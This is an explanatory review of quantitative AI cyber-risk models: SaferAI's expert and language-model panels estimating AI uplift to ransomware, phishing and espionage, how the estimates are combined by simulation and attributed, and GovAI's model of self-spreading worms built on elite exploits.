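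Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but can't remove an error that everyone shares, and SaferAI's experts all started from the same baseline figures. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first round, because experts tend to stay too close to the first number they see. But SaferAI had a good reason to show the baseline at the start. Without it, an expert's answer would combine an opinion about ransomware today with one about what AI adds. A compromise would be to ask for each expert's own baseline first and then reveal SaferAI's.

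SaferAI ran a small test of whether an expert would notice wrong baseline figures. The researchers changed three success rates in a risk model, rewrote the reasons given for them to match, and gave the model to a reviewer with a warning that some values might be false.

| Stage | Original | Changed to | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | A little high, maybe 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 90% | A little high |
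| Collection | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the gang |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the reviewer's views were closer to the original figures each time. This is clear for execution and collection, but for privilege escalation, "a little high" could just as well mean 85% as 70%, so the false figure may have influenced the reviewer. The reviewer also knew to look for mistakes. The nine experts in the main study had the task of estimating AI's effect, so they had less reason to question the baseline.

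## Using language models as simulated experts

The nine human experts covered only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios. Covering the other eight could have taken each expert up to eight more months of part-time work, and Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that few people know both AI and the relevant risk area well. SaferAI therefore had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, role-play security specialists and estimate AI's effect in those eight scenarios. SaferAI's researchers still provided the baselines.

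### Five roles and one reviewer

SaferAI wrote descriptions of five specialists: a network defender with ten years' experience, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each description includes a leaning, such as the defender being conservative about what attackers can do. The researchers hoped that this would produce more varied opinions.

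Murray and colleagues describe how the prompts take the model through each estimate:

1. The model receives its role and the baseline figures for the risk factor.
2. It breaks a benchmark task, the hardest one that the imagined AI can solve, into steps and judges how difficult they are.
3. It reasons about what an AI at that level could do for an attacker.
4. It gives a first estimate of the risk factor.
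5. It considers the range around that estimate and what the range would imply.
6. It gives its final estimate and range.

The simulated experts don't discuss anything. SaferAI tried a second round with feedback, but the estimates hardly improved, so it used only one.

With ten benchmark tasks and five roles, a scenario with ten risk factors needs 500 estimates, and nine such scenarios need 4,500. One human expert checked all the uplift values for implausible ones. A reviewer can catch absurd values, but SaferAI's test with false baseline figures suggests that a reviewer could miss a consistent bias in one direction.

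### Comparison with the human experts

The simulated experts also made estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario, so SaferAI could compare them with the nine humans. Their estimated success rates for attack stages were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%.

The close match on success rates is only limited evidence of the language model's skill. Everyone started from the same baseline, and few people would expect AI to make a stage less likely to succeed, so the plausible answers lie close together. For example, 80% of attempts at the final stage succeed without AI. Always estimating 90%, whatever the AI's capability, would be off by at most 12.5% in relative terms from any answer between 80% and 100%. SaferAI would need to show that the language model does better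 than simple rules like this one.

The risk model multiplies the estimated quantities together, so gaps between the human and language model estimates compound. When SaferAI ran the full model with each set, the human estimates produced a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

Some of this gap comes from comparing averages, because a few very high estimates pull the human average above the middle half of the human estimates. Lorenz and Fritz, who reran the human study with other language models, report that the nine humans' first-round estimates for the hardest task averaged 52 gangs, while their final median was 30. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a median of 27, close to the human median but only about half the human average. A simulated panel's estimates can therefore be close to those of most experts and still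 miss much of the expected damage, if the few experts with very high estimates are right.

Unlike the simulated experts' estimates, the human estimates also became more heavy-tailed as AI capability rose, which makes sense because nobody had seen an AI at the saturated level. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated totals may be systematically too low. They add that in earlier SaferAI experiments, too, the model's estimates resembled those of the more cautious humans. Quarks and colleagues describe those experiments in a separate technical report.

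The simulated experts sometimes give inconsistent reasons for their estimates. For lateral movement, they treat network segmentation (dividing a network into separately protected parts) as a barrier that AI can't overcome. For recovery costs, they argue that AI would add little because small firms have limited segmentation and attackers can already reach most systems. SaferAI's baseline notes support the second view. The lateral movement estimates may still be about right, but the reason given for them is poor.

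### Estimates that fall as AI improves

Both the human and the simulated experts had to assume that an AI that could solve a harder task could also solve all the easier ones. For some risk factors, the simulated experts still gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may depend on how relevant a task is to the attack stage, or may reflect difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking does. They also note that the humans saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

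Lorenz and Fritz let each simulated expert see its earlier answers, which makes the answers more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. In their rerun of SaferAI's pilot, the panels' estimates rose with task difficulty.

### Why AI seems to reduce risk in two scenarios

In two scenarios, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage is lower in the 2025 state-of-the-art setting than in the baseline. Murray and colleagues believe two causes together produced this result.

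The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of 2025 would cause friction by misleading attackers and getting in their way. In the large-firm scenario, they applied this argument to the size of the ransom. Bad tools do waste people's time, but an attacker can stop using an AI that doesn't help, and the simulated experts acknowledged that an OC5 group could probably limit the friction. Even so, small reductions compound because the model multiplies its four risk factors. Taking 5% off each lowers the total by 19%.

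The other cause, which is unrelated to AI, is that the simulated experts often replaced the baseline ranges they saw with narrow, symmetric ones. Many baseline ranges are wide and extend much further above the best guess than below it, so replacing them this way lowers the mean, even if the best guess rises.

The small-firm ransomware baseline can illustrate the problem, although total risk didn't fall in that scenario. For quantities, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, a curve whose mean is

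**mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6**

The baseline ranges in the table come from SaferAI, and the estimates for attackers with AI are invented. For simplicity, the table treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values.

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs, baseline | 1 | 10 | 40 | 13.5 |
| Gangs, with AI | 8 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
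| Attempts per gang, baseline | 75 | 200 | 500 | 229 |
| Attempts per gang, with AI | 180 | 210 | 240 | 210 |

Both best guesses rise with AI, and their product rises by about 16%, from 2,000 attempts a year to 2,310. But the product of the means falls by 25%, from about 3,090 to 2,310. The baseline range for the number of gangs is wide because nobody has a good count of them, and their use of AI doesn't make the count more accurate. If the simulated expert had kept this uncertainty and raised all three numbers for gangs by 10%, the mean would also have risen by 10%.

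SaferAI treats the ends of its baseline ranges as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the number of gangs could exceed 40. This raises the baseline mean further and makes the artificial drop larger.

Besides the two scenarios where the total fell, Murray and colleagues found that the problem lowered some risk factors in the data breach, access broker and denial-of-service scenarios, where larger increases in other factors outweighed it. The problem can also create false uplift. For example, the baseline range for gaining administrator rights runs from 25% to 90% around a best guess of 70%, so it extends further below the best guess than above it. A narrow, symmetric range around the same best guess would raise the mean.

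Comparing best guesses would help separate the two causes. If the best guess with AI is below the baseline best guess, the simulated expert predicted friction, but if only the mean is lower, the range caused the drop. SaferAI could avoid the problem in future by asking how much AI would multiply each baseline figure, then applying that multiplier to the whole baseline range.

### How much depends on the choice of model

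The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the humans did. Murray and colleagues think the five roles may have been too similar to produce a real variety of opinions.

In Lorenz and Fritz's results, the choice of model affected the estimates more than the expert role it was assigned. When they reran the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, different roles on the same model gave first-round answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same role on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After a round of feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In their rerun of the pilot, replacing the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the average by only two or three points.

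For quantities, the choice of model made an enormous difference. These are the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest task, with the total number of attempts worked out from them:

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Nine humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| **Total attempts per year** | **2,000** | **8,370** | **157,500** | **12,000** |

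The total from Opus 4.1 is almost 19 times the total from GPT-5.1. The models' written reasons don't explain the gap, since the same obstacles, such as police action and a crowded market, appear about equally often in both sets.

SaferAI's finding that simulated experts are cautious may therefore apply only to Sonnet 4.5 with SaferAI's prompts. If SaferAI had used Opus 4.1, its results for the other eight scenarios might have been many times higher. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within one panel. Their rerun of the ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, so measuring this disagreement by running nine similar scenarios on both models would cost only roughly $800.

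Feedback between simulated experts can make the estimates worse. Four of the five Opus 4.1 roles misread the ambiguous question about ransoms and started from $165,000 instead of the intended $550,000. The fifth interpreted the question as intended and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after the feedback showed that it was an outlier. The $165,000 starting figure is 70% too low, which matches the largest gap SaferAI found between simulated and human estimates of quantities. This may be a coincidence, but SaferAI should check whether Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake.

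### Tests with known answers

Nobody can check an estimate of how many gangs a future AI would create, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the models to predict it from descriptions of the agents and the other agents' scores. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report on the nine scenarios.

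Across three benchmarks, including Cybench and BountyBench, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 estimated scores with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models didn't seem to be relying on memorised results, because their errors on Cybench were about three to four times larger when they had to recall the scores without any context.

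This is good evidence that language models can predict how well an AI will do on a benchmark. SaferAI needs to know what criminals would do with that AI, which is harder to predict. The tests also revealed two weaknesses that matter for SaferAI's use. The models' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent the models had seen, and the saturated setting requires a similar kind of extrapolation.

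The models gave low estimates in another field too. Lorenz and Fritz reran a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, while the human median was 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

### What agreement with nine humans can validate

The comparison on small-firm ransomware shows that Sonnet 4.5 can estimate success rates similarly to human experts when given the same baseline figures. The model is therefore less likely to have grossly misunderstood those questions. Its estimates may still be wrong, because the human experts may be wrong too. People and language models learn about ransomware from many of the same public reports, so they could easily share the same errors.

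A simulated expert could also give the same number as a human while estimating something else, because the two read the question differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of SaferAI's researchers wrote that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

The validation's biggest gap is that it covers only one scenario, probably one of the easiest to estimate. Security companies publish a lot about ransomware, and court cases reveal how some gangs work, but far less is public about the top hacking units of leading states. Both scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce risk were among the eight that no human panel estimated. A second panel would be most useful for OC5 espionage, where the simulated experts had the least evidence and all four risk factors fell.

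## Combining the estimates and reading the result

SaferAI now has each expert's best guess and range for every risk factor at several levels of AI ability. It wants to combine these into an estimate of annual damage that also shows how unsure the experts are. Multiplying the best guesses would ignore the ranges. Multiplying all the low ends, and then all the high ends, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the factors are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

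SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values to get a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The distribution of these totals shows how likely different amounts of damage are.

Businesses already estimate cyber risk in this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) as the most mature earlier attempt. FAIR splits risk into how often threats arise, how vulnerable the target is and how much it would lose, then combines the three in a simulation. It cannot trace how a particular AI ability helps an attacker, which SaferAI's benchmark positions are meant to do.

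### Turning a range into a curve

The computer can only draw random values from a full probability distribution, so SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's numbers. If an expert thinks 15 gangs would use a certain AI and is 80% confident that the true number is between 8 and 40, the fitted curve should peak at 15 and have about 80% of its area between 8 and 40.

SaferAI models probabilities with beta distributions, which run from 0 to 1 and can be skewed in either direction. It models quantities such as the number of gangs with PERT distributions, which are beta distributions rescaled to run between a minimum and a maximum. SaferAI sets the minimum and maximum to the values that best fit the expert's range.

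The best guess becomes the peak of the curve, not its mean, because research on expert judgement suggests that people tend to report the value they find most likely. When the curves are lopsided, averaging or multiplying these most likely values gives a number with no clear meaning. The computer can instead calculate the mean, or any other statistic, from the whole curve.

### One expert at a time

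For a given AI system, the simulation runs as follows:

1. Set the system's positions on Cybench and BountyBench.
2. Pick one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
3. Draw one value for every attack stage and every quantity, all from that expert's curves.
4. Multiply the values to get a total for annual damage.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

The pooled totals are the result. Each expert supplies the same share of the draws, but one with extreme views can still have a large effect on the mean.

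SaferAI keeps each expert's answers together because they tend to be related. Someone who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will probably give high numbers for several factors. For example, one expert might expect 20 gangs with a 5% success rate, and another 100 gangs with a 15% success rate. At 200 attempts per gang, the first expects 200 successful attacks a year and the second expects 3,000, for an average of 1,600. If the computer mixed their answers, half of the draws would pair one expert's number of gangs with the other's success rate, a combination neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 1,200.

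This method captures a connection between factors only if it shows up as differences between experts. After picking an expert, the computer draws the number of gangs and the success rate independently, even if that expert believes a higher success rate would attract more gangs.

Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models treat their variables as independent or only weakly related, while Bayesian networks can represent the dependencies. SaferAI builds its models as Bayesian networks but includes few of the possible links. In its models, factors depend on a benchmark position, and attack stages depend on earlier stages. Murray and colleagues mention copulas, a statistical tool for making variables rise and fall together, but leave them out for simplicity. Adding them would also require experts to estimate how strongly the factors are linked, which is probably harder than estimating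 the factors themselves.

### What the curves leave out

Murray and colleagues chose Beta and PERT distributions partly because both have a maximum, which rules out impossible values such as a success rate of 120%. They list log-normal and gamma distributions, which have no maximum, as alternatives for costs, but they wanted to use one family of curves throughout.

A distribution with a maximum excludes the very large values that matter for tail risk. In the ransomware baseline, recovery costs most likely average $650,000, with a range of $0.3–1.5 million. A PERT distribution that fits these numbers ends at about $2.2 million, so the simulation can never draw a higher cost. A log-normal distribution with the same range would exceed that about 0.8% of the time. This difference is fairly small, so switching distributions alone wouldn't change the estimated tail risk much.

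A bigger problem is that the experts' ranges are for averages, and the simulation doesn't model individual years. Suppose that attacks on a certain type of power utility succeed once every ten years on average and cost $1 billion each time. The expected annual damage is $100 million. SaferAI's method would produce a distribution around that figure, reflecting uncertainty about the frequency and the cost. The actual damage would be zero in most years and $1 billion in about one year in ten.

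Murray and colleagues describe a possible extension with two loops. The outer loop would draw the averages, as the current model does, and the inner loop would then simulate individual years. A modeller could then estimate the chance of a year with more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the current model can only estimate the chance that the long-run average is above some amount. The distinction matters less for small-firm ransomware, because with over a hundred successful attacks a year, good and bad luck partly cancel out.

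### The ransomware example with AI

SaferAI has published the simulated experts' estimates for small-firm ransomware, based on 100,000 draws. The table compares the most likely values with the baseline. The table's success rates and totals with AI come from multiplying SaferAI's most likely values together, and SaferAI didn't calculate them itself.

| | Baseline | 2025 state-of-the-art setting | Saturated setting |
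|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Annual damage** | **$104 million** | **$258 million** | **$590 million** |

In the 2025 state-of-the-art setting, each successful attack causes $703,000 in recovery costs and carries a 33.7% chance of a ransom payment averaging $627,000.

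Damage rises to 2.5 times the baseline in the first setting and to 5.7 times in the second, although no single factor rises to much more than twice its baseline value. The probability of success more than doubles in the saturated setting because several stages each improve a little. Initial access rises from 60% to 77%, execution from 50% to 60%, and privilege escalation from 70% to 82%.

A small part of the increase has nothing to do with AI. SaferAI didn't ask about AI's effect on four of the stages, but their combined success rate still rises from 59% in the baseline to 62% in the saturated setting. This is probably because the curve fitting doesn't reproduce the original best guesses exactly.

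#### Why the simulated totals look so different

SaferAI's simulation gives much lower central figures than the multiplication does, with very wide ranges around them. The ranges in this table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws.

| | Most likely values multiplied | Peak of the simulated totals | Range of the simulated totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 state-of-the-art setting | $258 million | $103 million | $8.8 million–$1.75 billion |
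| Saturated setting | $590 million | $196 million | $30 million–$2.9 billion |

The peak is lower because multiplying the most likely value of each factor usually does not give the most likely product. Suppose two independent factors each have a 35% chance of being 1, a 40% chance of being 2 and a 25% chance of being 5. The most likely value of each is 2, and 2 × 2 = 4, but the product is 4 only 16% of the time. The most likely product is 2, which occurs 28% of the time because either factor can be 1 while the other is 2. The mean product is 5.76, higher than both, because the product is sometimes 10 or 25.

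The ransomware model multiplies many more factors, several with skewed ranges, so the effect is stronger. In the 2025 state-of-the-art setting, the most likely values for the nine stages multiply to an 11% chance of success, but the most likely overall probability in the simulation is only 1.6%. An attack succeeds only if all nine stages do, so a low draw at any stage lowers the whole product.

The exact location of a peak also depends on how the analyst smooths the draws. SaferAI used kernel density estimation, which replaces each draw with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. Under the rule SaferAI chose, the bell curves are wider when the draws are more spread out. The totals range from under $10 million to well over $1 billion, so the curves could easily be wide enough to shift the peak.

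#### Comparing like with like

SaferAI's published baseline of $102 million comes from multiplication, not simulation, so it is better compared with other multiplied figures. That comparison gives increases in ransomware damage of 2.5 times for the AI of 2025 and 5.7 times for the saturated setting. Comparing the baseline with simulated peaks is misleading, because the baseline would also have a lower peak if it went through the same simulation. The simulated peak for 2025 is $103 million, which would wrongly suggest that AI made no difference, and the peak for the saturated setting would wrongly suggest that AI only roughly doubles the damage.

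The best comparison uses means, since expected annual damage is a mean by definition. Unlike the peak, the mean accounts for unlikely but very expensive outcomes. In the saturated setting, 5% of the draws are above $2.9 billion. These draws alone add at least $145 million (0.05 × $2.9 billion) to the mean, an amount equal to about three-quarters of the peak value. In the 2025 state-of-the-art setting, the top 5% of draws add at least $87 million.

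The baseline mean is also well above $102 million. Fitting the same types of curve to SaferAI's baseline ranges gives roughly $200 million. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the choice of statistic matters even before the model includes the effect of AI. Much of the gap comes from the number of gangs, whose curve peaks at 10 but has a mean of about 18.

SaferAI's main charts show the mean with AI divided by the mean without it. Its error bars cover the middle half of the AI-assisted distribution. In the human panel's version, more than three-quarters of the draws are below the mean. SaferAI has also published charts of median damage, which are less sensitive to the highest estimates. Both statistics are valid, but only the mean can be compared with a limit on expected damage.

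### Dividing up the increase

A security team or a developer will want to know which factor causes the increase, but the answer isn't obvious because the effect of changing one factor depends on the other three, as in the invented extortion example.

SaferAI handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. The analyst switches the factors one at a time from their baseline values to their AI-assisted values and records how much each switch adds. The analyst repeats this for every possible order and gives each factor the average of what it added.

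With four factors there are 24 possible orders, but SaferAI doesn't need to go through them, because it works with the logarithm of the damage. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

**log(total with AI / baseline total) = log(ratio of actors) + log(ratio of attempts) + log(ratio of success probabilities) + log(ratio of damage per success)**

Each factor now adds the same amount whatever the order, so its Shapley value is the logarithm of its own ratio. For the saturated ransomware figures, the natural logarithms are 0.57, 0.22, 0.79 and 0.15, which sum to 1.73. Dividing each by 1.73 gives the shares in the table. The last column shows how much lower the $590 million total would be if AI left that row's factor at its baseline value.

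| Factor | Ratio to baseline | Share of the increase | Reduction if AI had no effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1.77 | 33% | $257 million |
| Attempts per gang | 1.25 | 13% | $118 million |
| Probability of success | 2.20 | 46% | $322 million |
| Damage per success | 1.16 | 9% | $82 million |

These figures again come from the multiplied most likely values. SaferAI's own attribution uses means, so its shares will differ somewhat.

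The shares are useful for ranking the factors, but they can mislead someone who is choosing a safeguard. The probability of success has a 46% share, yet a safeguard that stopped AI from raising it would prevent $322 million of the $486 million that AI adds, or 66%. The reductions for the four factors add up to far more than $486 million because the safeguards would prevent some of the same damage. A developer comparing safeguards should therefore calculate the damage with and without each one.

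SaferAI's percentages also don't show how large the overall increase is. The shares are the same whether every factor rises by 1% or every factor doubles. If AI raises some factors and lowers others, SaferAI divides by the sum of the absolute values and gives the factors that fell a negative share. For instance, if one factor doubles and another halves, their shares are 50% and −50%, although the total damage hasn't changed.

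#### Finding the bottlenecks

The stages where AI helps most aren't always the stages where attackers fail most. SaferAI measures failure with a score based on the logarithm of each stage's success rate, so harder stages score higher. It has published these results for the human panel's version of the ransomware model.

Without AI, privilege escalation is a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement, even though its most likely success rate in the baseline estimates is higher, at 70% against 65%. This is probably because the range for privilege escalation goes down to 25%, which pulls its mean to a little over 60%, below the mean for lateral movement.

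In the 2025 state-of-the-art setting, lateral movement becomes the bigger of the two bottlenecks. Initial access is the second-biggest bottleneck both without AI and with 2025 AI, but it becomes relatively less important in the saturated setting. If the experts are right, a firm that relies mainly on keeping attackers out will benefit less from doing so as AI improves, and defences inside the network will matter more.

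However, the human and simulated experts may disagree about where AI helps. In the human panel's results for the 2025 state-of-the-art setting, privilege escalation accounts for most of the rise in the success rate. In the simulated experts' most likely values, the largest gain is at execution, which rises from 50% to 61%. Part of this difference could arise because the human panel's results are means rather than most likely values. But a defender deciding which stage to protect first would reach a different answer depending on which experts' estimates they used.

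### Results across the nine scenarios

The nine-scenario results below come from the simulated experts. SaferAI calls these results illustrative, not forecasts of actual risk in the coming years. It considers them suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to work on first, but not yet for decisions that need exact numbers.

In the 2025 state-of-the-art setting, mean annual damage is higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions are OC5 espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the decrease is at least partly an artefact of how the simulated experts gave their ranges. Damage is higher in the saturated setting than in the 2025 one.

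OC1 phishing has the largest increase in the 2025 setting. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. This is plausible, but the estimate is only weakly tied to the evidence because neither benchmark tests those skills.

In the large-infrastructure scenario, by contrast, the simulated experts repeatedly wrote that AI in the 2025 setting couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits. They wrote that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could, so the estimated probability of a successful attack rises once AI reaches that level. A company that extrapolated from the small effect of earlier systems would be unprepared for the jump.

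SaferAI found no clear relationship between the attackers' skill and the size of the uplift. This result can't settle the common argument about whether AI mostly helps amateurs or experts, because the nine scenarios also differ in their targets, their methods and how badly the range artefact affects them.

#### No single factor dominates

The factor that contributes most in one scenario can be unimportant or even negative in another. A safeguard aimed at one factor, such as the number of new attackers, would therefore be much more effective against some attacks than others.

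The only consistent result is that the number of attempts per actor is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts argued that police would be more likely to detect attackers who launched more attacks, and that attackers would lack the infrastructure to do so. The human panel debated the same points about ransomware gangs but didn't reach agreement. This finding could change if AI agents can run many attacks at once with little supervision.

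#### The stages that AI affects most

Five attack stages contribute most to the change in the probability of success: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. Their ranking differs between scenarios, and the contribution of initial access is sometimes negative, probably because of the same range artefact.

SaferAI's method makes this result less informative than it seems. In the ransomware model, SaferAI asked about AI's effect on only these five stages, so the other four could hardly have come out as important. Leaving them out was reasonable, since raising a stage's probability of success from 85% to 100% multiplies the total by less than 1.2. But the result mainly shows where attackers have room to improve, and is weaker evidence about what AI is good at.

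#### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

SaferAI also reports three narrower kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the change in how often attacks succeed:

**efficacy uplift = mean probability of success with AI / mean probability of success without AI**

In the 2025 setting, efficacy improves in every scenario except OC2 data breach and OC5 espionage. In the saturated setting, it improves further in every scenario except espionage, where it stays about the same. Higher efficacy makes crime more profitable, because attackers waste less effort on failed attempts.

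Volume uplift is the change in the number of attacks, whether or not they succeed:

**volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor with AI) / (actors × attempts per actor without AI)**

It is highest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breach in both settings. The number of attacks rises in most scenarios but falls for espionage in the 2025 setting.

The total uplift is the product of volume uplift, efficacy uplift and the change in damage per success, as long as the factors are independent. In the saturated ransomware example, the most likely values give 2.2 × 2.2 × 1.16, or about 5.7.

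Splitting the total in this way shows whether security teams face more attacks, which means more alerts to process, or a higher success rate, which calls for better defences. In the data breach scenario, attacks succeed slightly less often with the AI of 2025, but total damage rises because there are many more of them. In the large-firm ransomware scenario, attacks succeed more often, but the estimated total falls because of other factors, including the size of the ransom.

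SaferAI's only evidence on target uplift, the move to bigger victims, comes from the trends within its two pairs of scenarios. In the ransomware pair, the number of gangs attacking small firms and the number of successful attacks on them both rise with AI, while the numbers for large firms change much less. If anything, this suggests AI makes small firms relatively more attractive targets.

In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers targeting large utilities rises relative to the number targeting small ones, mainly between the 2025 and saturated settings. But successful attacks increase less against large utilities than against small ones. More groups may try bigger targets without getting much better at breaking into them.

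### How much the uncertainty grows

In almost every scenario, the distribution of total damage gets wider as AI ability increases, which a decision-maker who looked only at the mean would miss.

SaferAI also calculated how much each of the four factors contributes to the uncertainty. It used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total damage would change if an analyst learned the exact value of one factor. All four factors contribute similar amounts, and learning any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

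For small-firm ransomware, when all nine attack stages vary together, the simulated probability of success in the 2025 setting ranges from 0.4% to 15%, a factor of 34, while the number of gangs ranges from about 4 to 58, a factor of 16. The number of gangs had by far the largest effect in the baseline calculation, but that calculation varied only one stage at a time. A better count of gangs would still help, but researchers would also need data on failed attacks to narrow the range for the probability of success.

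## Modelling a rare, very costly attack: self-spreading worms

SaferAI's method works best for attacks that happen many times a year, because an average describes them fairly well. It works less well for worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Worms can do hardly any damage for years and then cost billions of dollars within days. Halstead and Righetti built their GovAI model for this kind of risk. It covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers, and it counts only economic losses.

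The model has three components: whether attackers can launch such a worm, whether they would be willing to, and how much damage it would do. It is then used to examine how the result changes if AI removes one technical obstacle.

### The bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti start from a list of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen happened before 2005, and lone hackers probably launched many of those. Better email filters and faster software updates then made worms much harder to spread. The list includes only two attacks since 2009, both in 2017. They were North Korea's WannaCry, which cost about $1 billion, and Russia's NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion.

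Both worms used exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed for spying. A hacking group leaked the exploits in April 2017, and both worms had been released by the end of June. Either the leak gave the two states exploits they couldn't make themselves, or they had similar ones and didn't want to use them up on a worm. Either way, exploits this powerful were scarce even for states.

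Halstead and Righetti call them "elite exploits" and define them by four features:

- The victim doesn't have to do anything, such as open an email.
- The attacker can run their own code on the computer remotely.
- That code has at least administrator rights.
- The exploit works against more than 10 million systems.

Prices support the idea that few people can make elite exploits. Brokers pay roughly $1–7 million for one, and developing it probably costs $100,000 to $1 million, while an OC2 hacker has at most $10,000 for an operation. If tens of thousands of lone hackers could produce such exploits, the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also had an AI model sort through Google's list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used. It found nine elite exploits from 2020 to 2025 and traced none to OC1 or OC2 attackers, though nobody outside the project has checked this analysis.

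There is also evidence that getting exploits isn't the only obstacle to launching such a worm. After the leak, anyone could download these exploits, yet no lone hacker launched a comparable worm before most computers had been patched. WannaCry's code was full of mistakes even though a state's hackers wrote it.

A worm might also spread without an elite exploit. Expert reviewers suggested combining several weaker exploits, or having the worm change its own code as it spreads. University of Toronto researchers have since built something close to the second idea, according to Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026). Their AI-driven worm exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network in a week by finding different flaws as it went. It was slow compared with WannaCry, which infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, but fixing a single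 flaw wouldn't stop it. AI could therefore increase the risk from worms before it can produce a single elite exploit, and the GovAI model would miss that increase because it leaves such worms out.

### The capability bar

The risk model uses a hypothetical test result called "Elite Exploit Uplift" instead of a benchmark score. In this hypothetical, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best AI models enables 25% of OC2 actors (lone hackers with moderate professional skill) to find the necessary flaws and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, the AI is also open-weight (anyone can download and modify it) and has no safeguards.

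This is much closer to the actual threat than a hacking puzzle, and it can't become saturated as Cybench did. But a study with 20 hackers would take five years of skilled work in total, and if five of them succeeded, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Even so, a few successes would be strong evidence that AI had made a difference, because almost no OC2 hacker can do this without it.

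### The survey

GovAI ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to get views other than the researchers' own. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025, though two experts completed only a shorter version. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered the second wave in December 2025 and January 2026.

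The first wave covered the components over three months, direct estimates of the total risk, and the effects of safeguards. The second covered only capability and willingness, over 12 months. Respondents read a 16-page version of the report without the researchers' estimates, so those estimates could not anchor their answers. Unlike SaferAI's experts, they could not discuss and revise their answers.

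The experts were a convenience sample, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. With four experts, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, which can be misleading. For example, some experts gave OC4 actors a 1–5% chance of being able to develop elite exploits and others gave more than 50%, so the median of 27% probably falls in the gap between the two groups.

### The inputs

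The table gives the median estimates, as percentages, assuming no further AI progress. Each cell lists the researchers' estimate first, then the experts', then the superforecasters'. The numbers of actors also come from the survey.

| Class of attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one would attack if able |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyists (about 1 million) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
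| OC2: lone professionals (10,000–100,000) | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| OC3: skilled groups (100–1,000) | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| OC4: states such as North Korea (10–50) | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| OC5: the most capable states (about 5) | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

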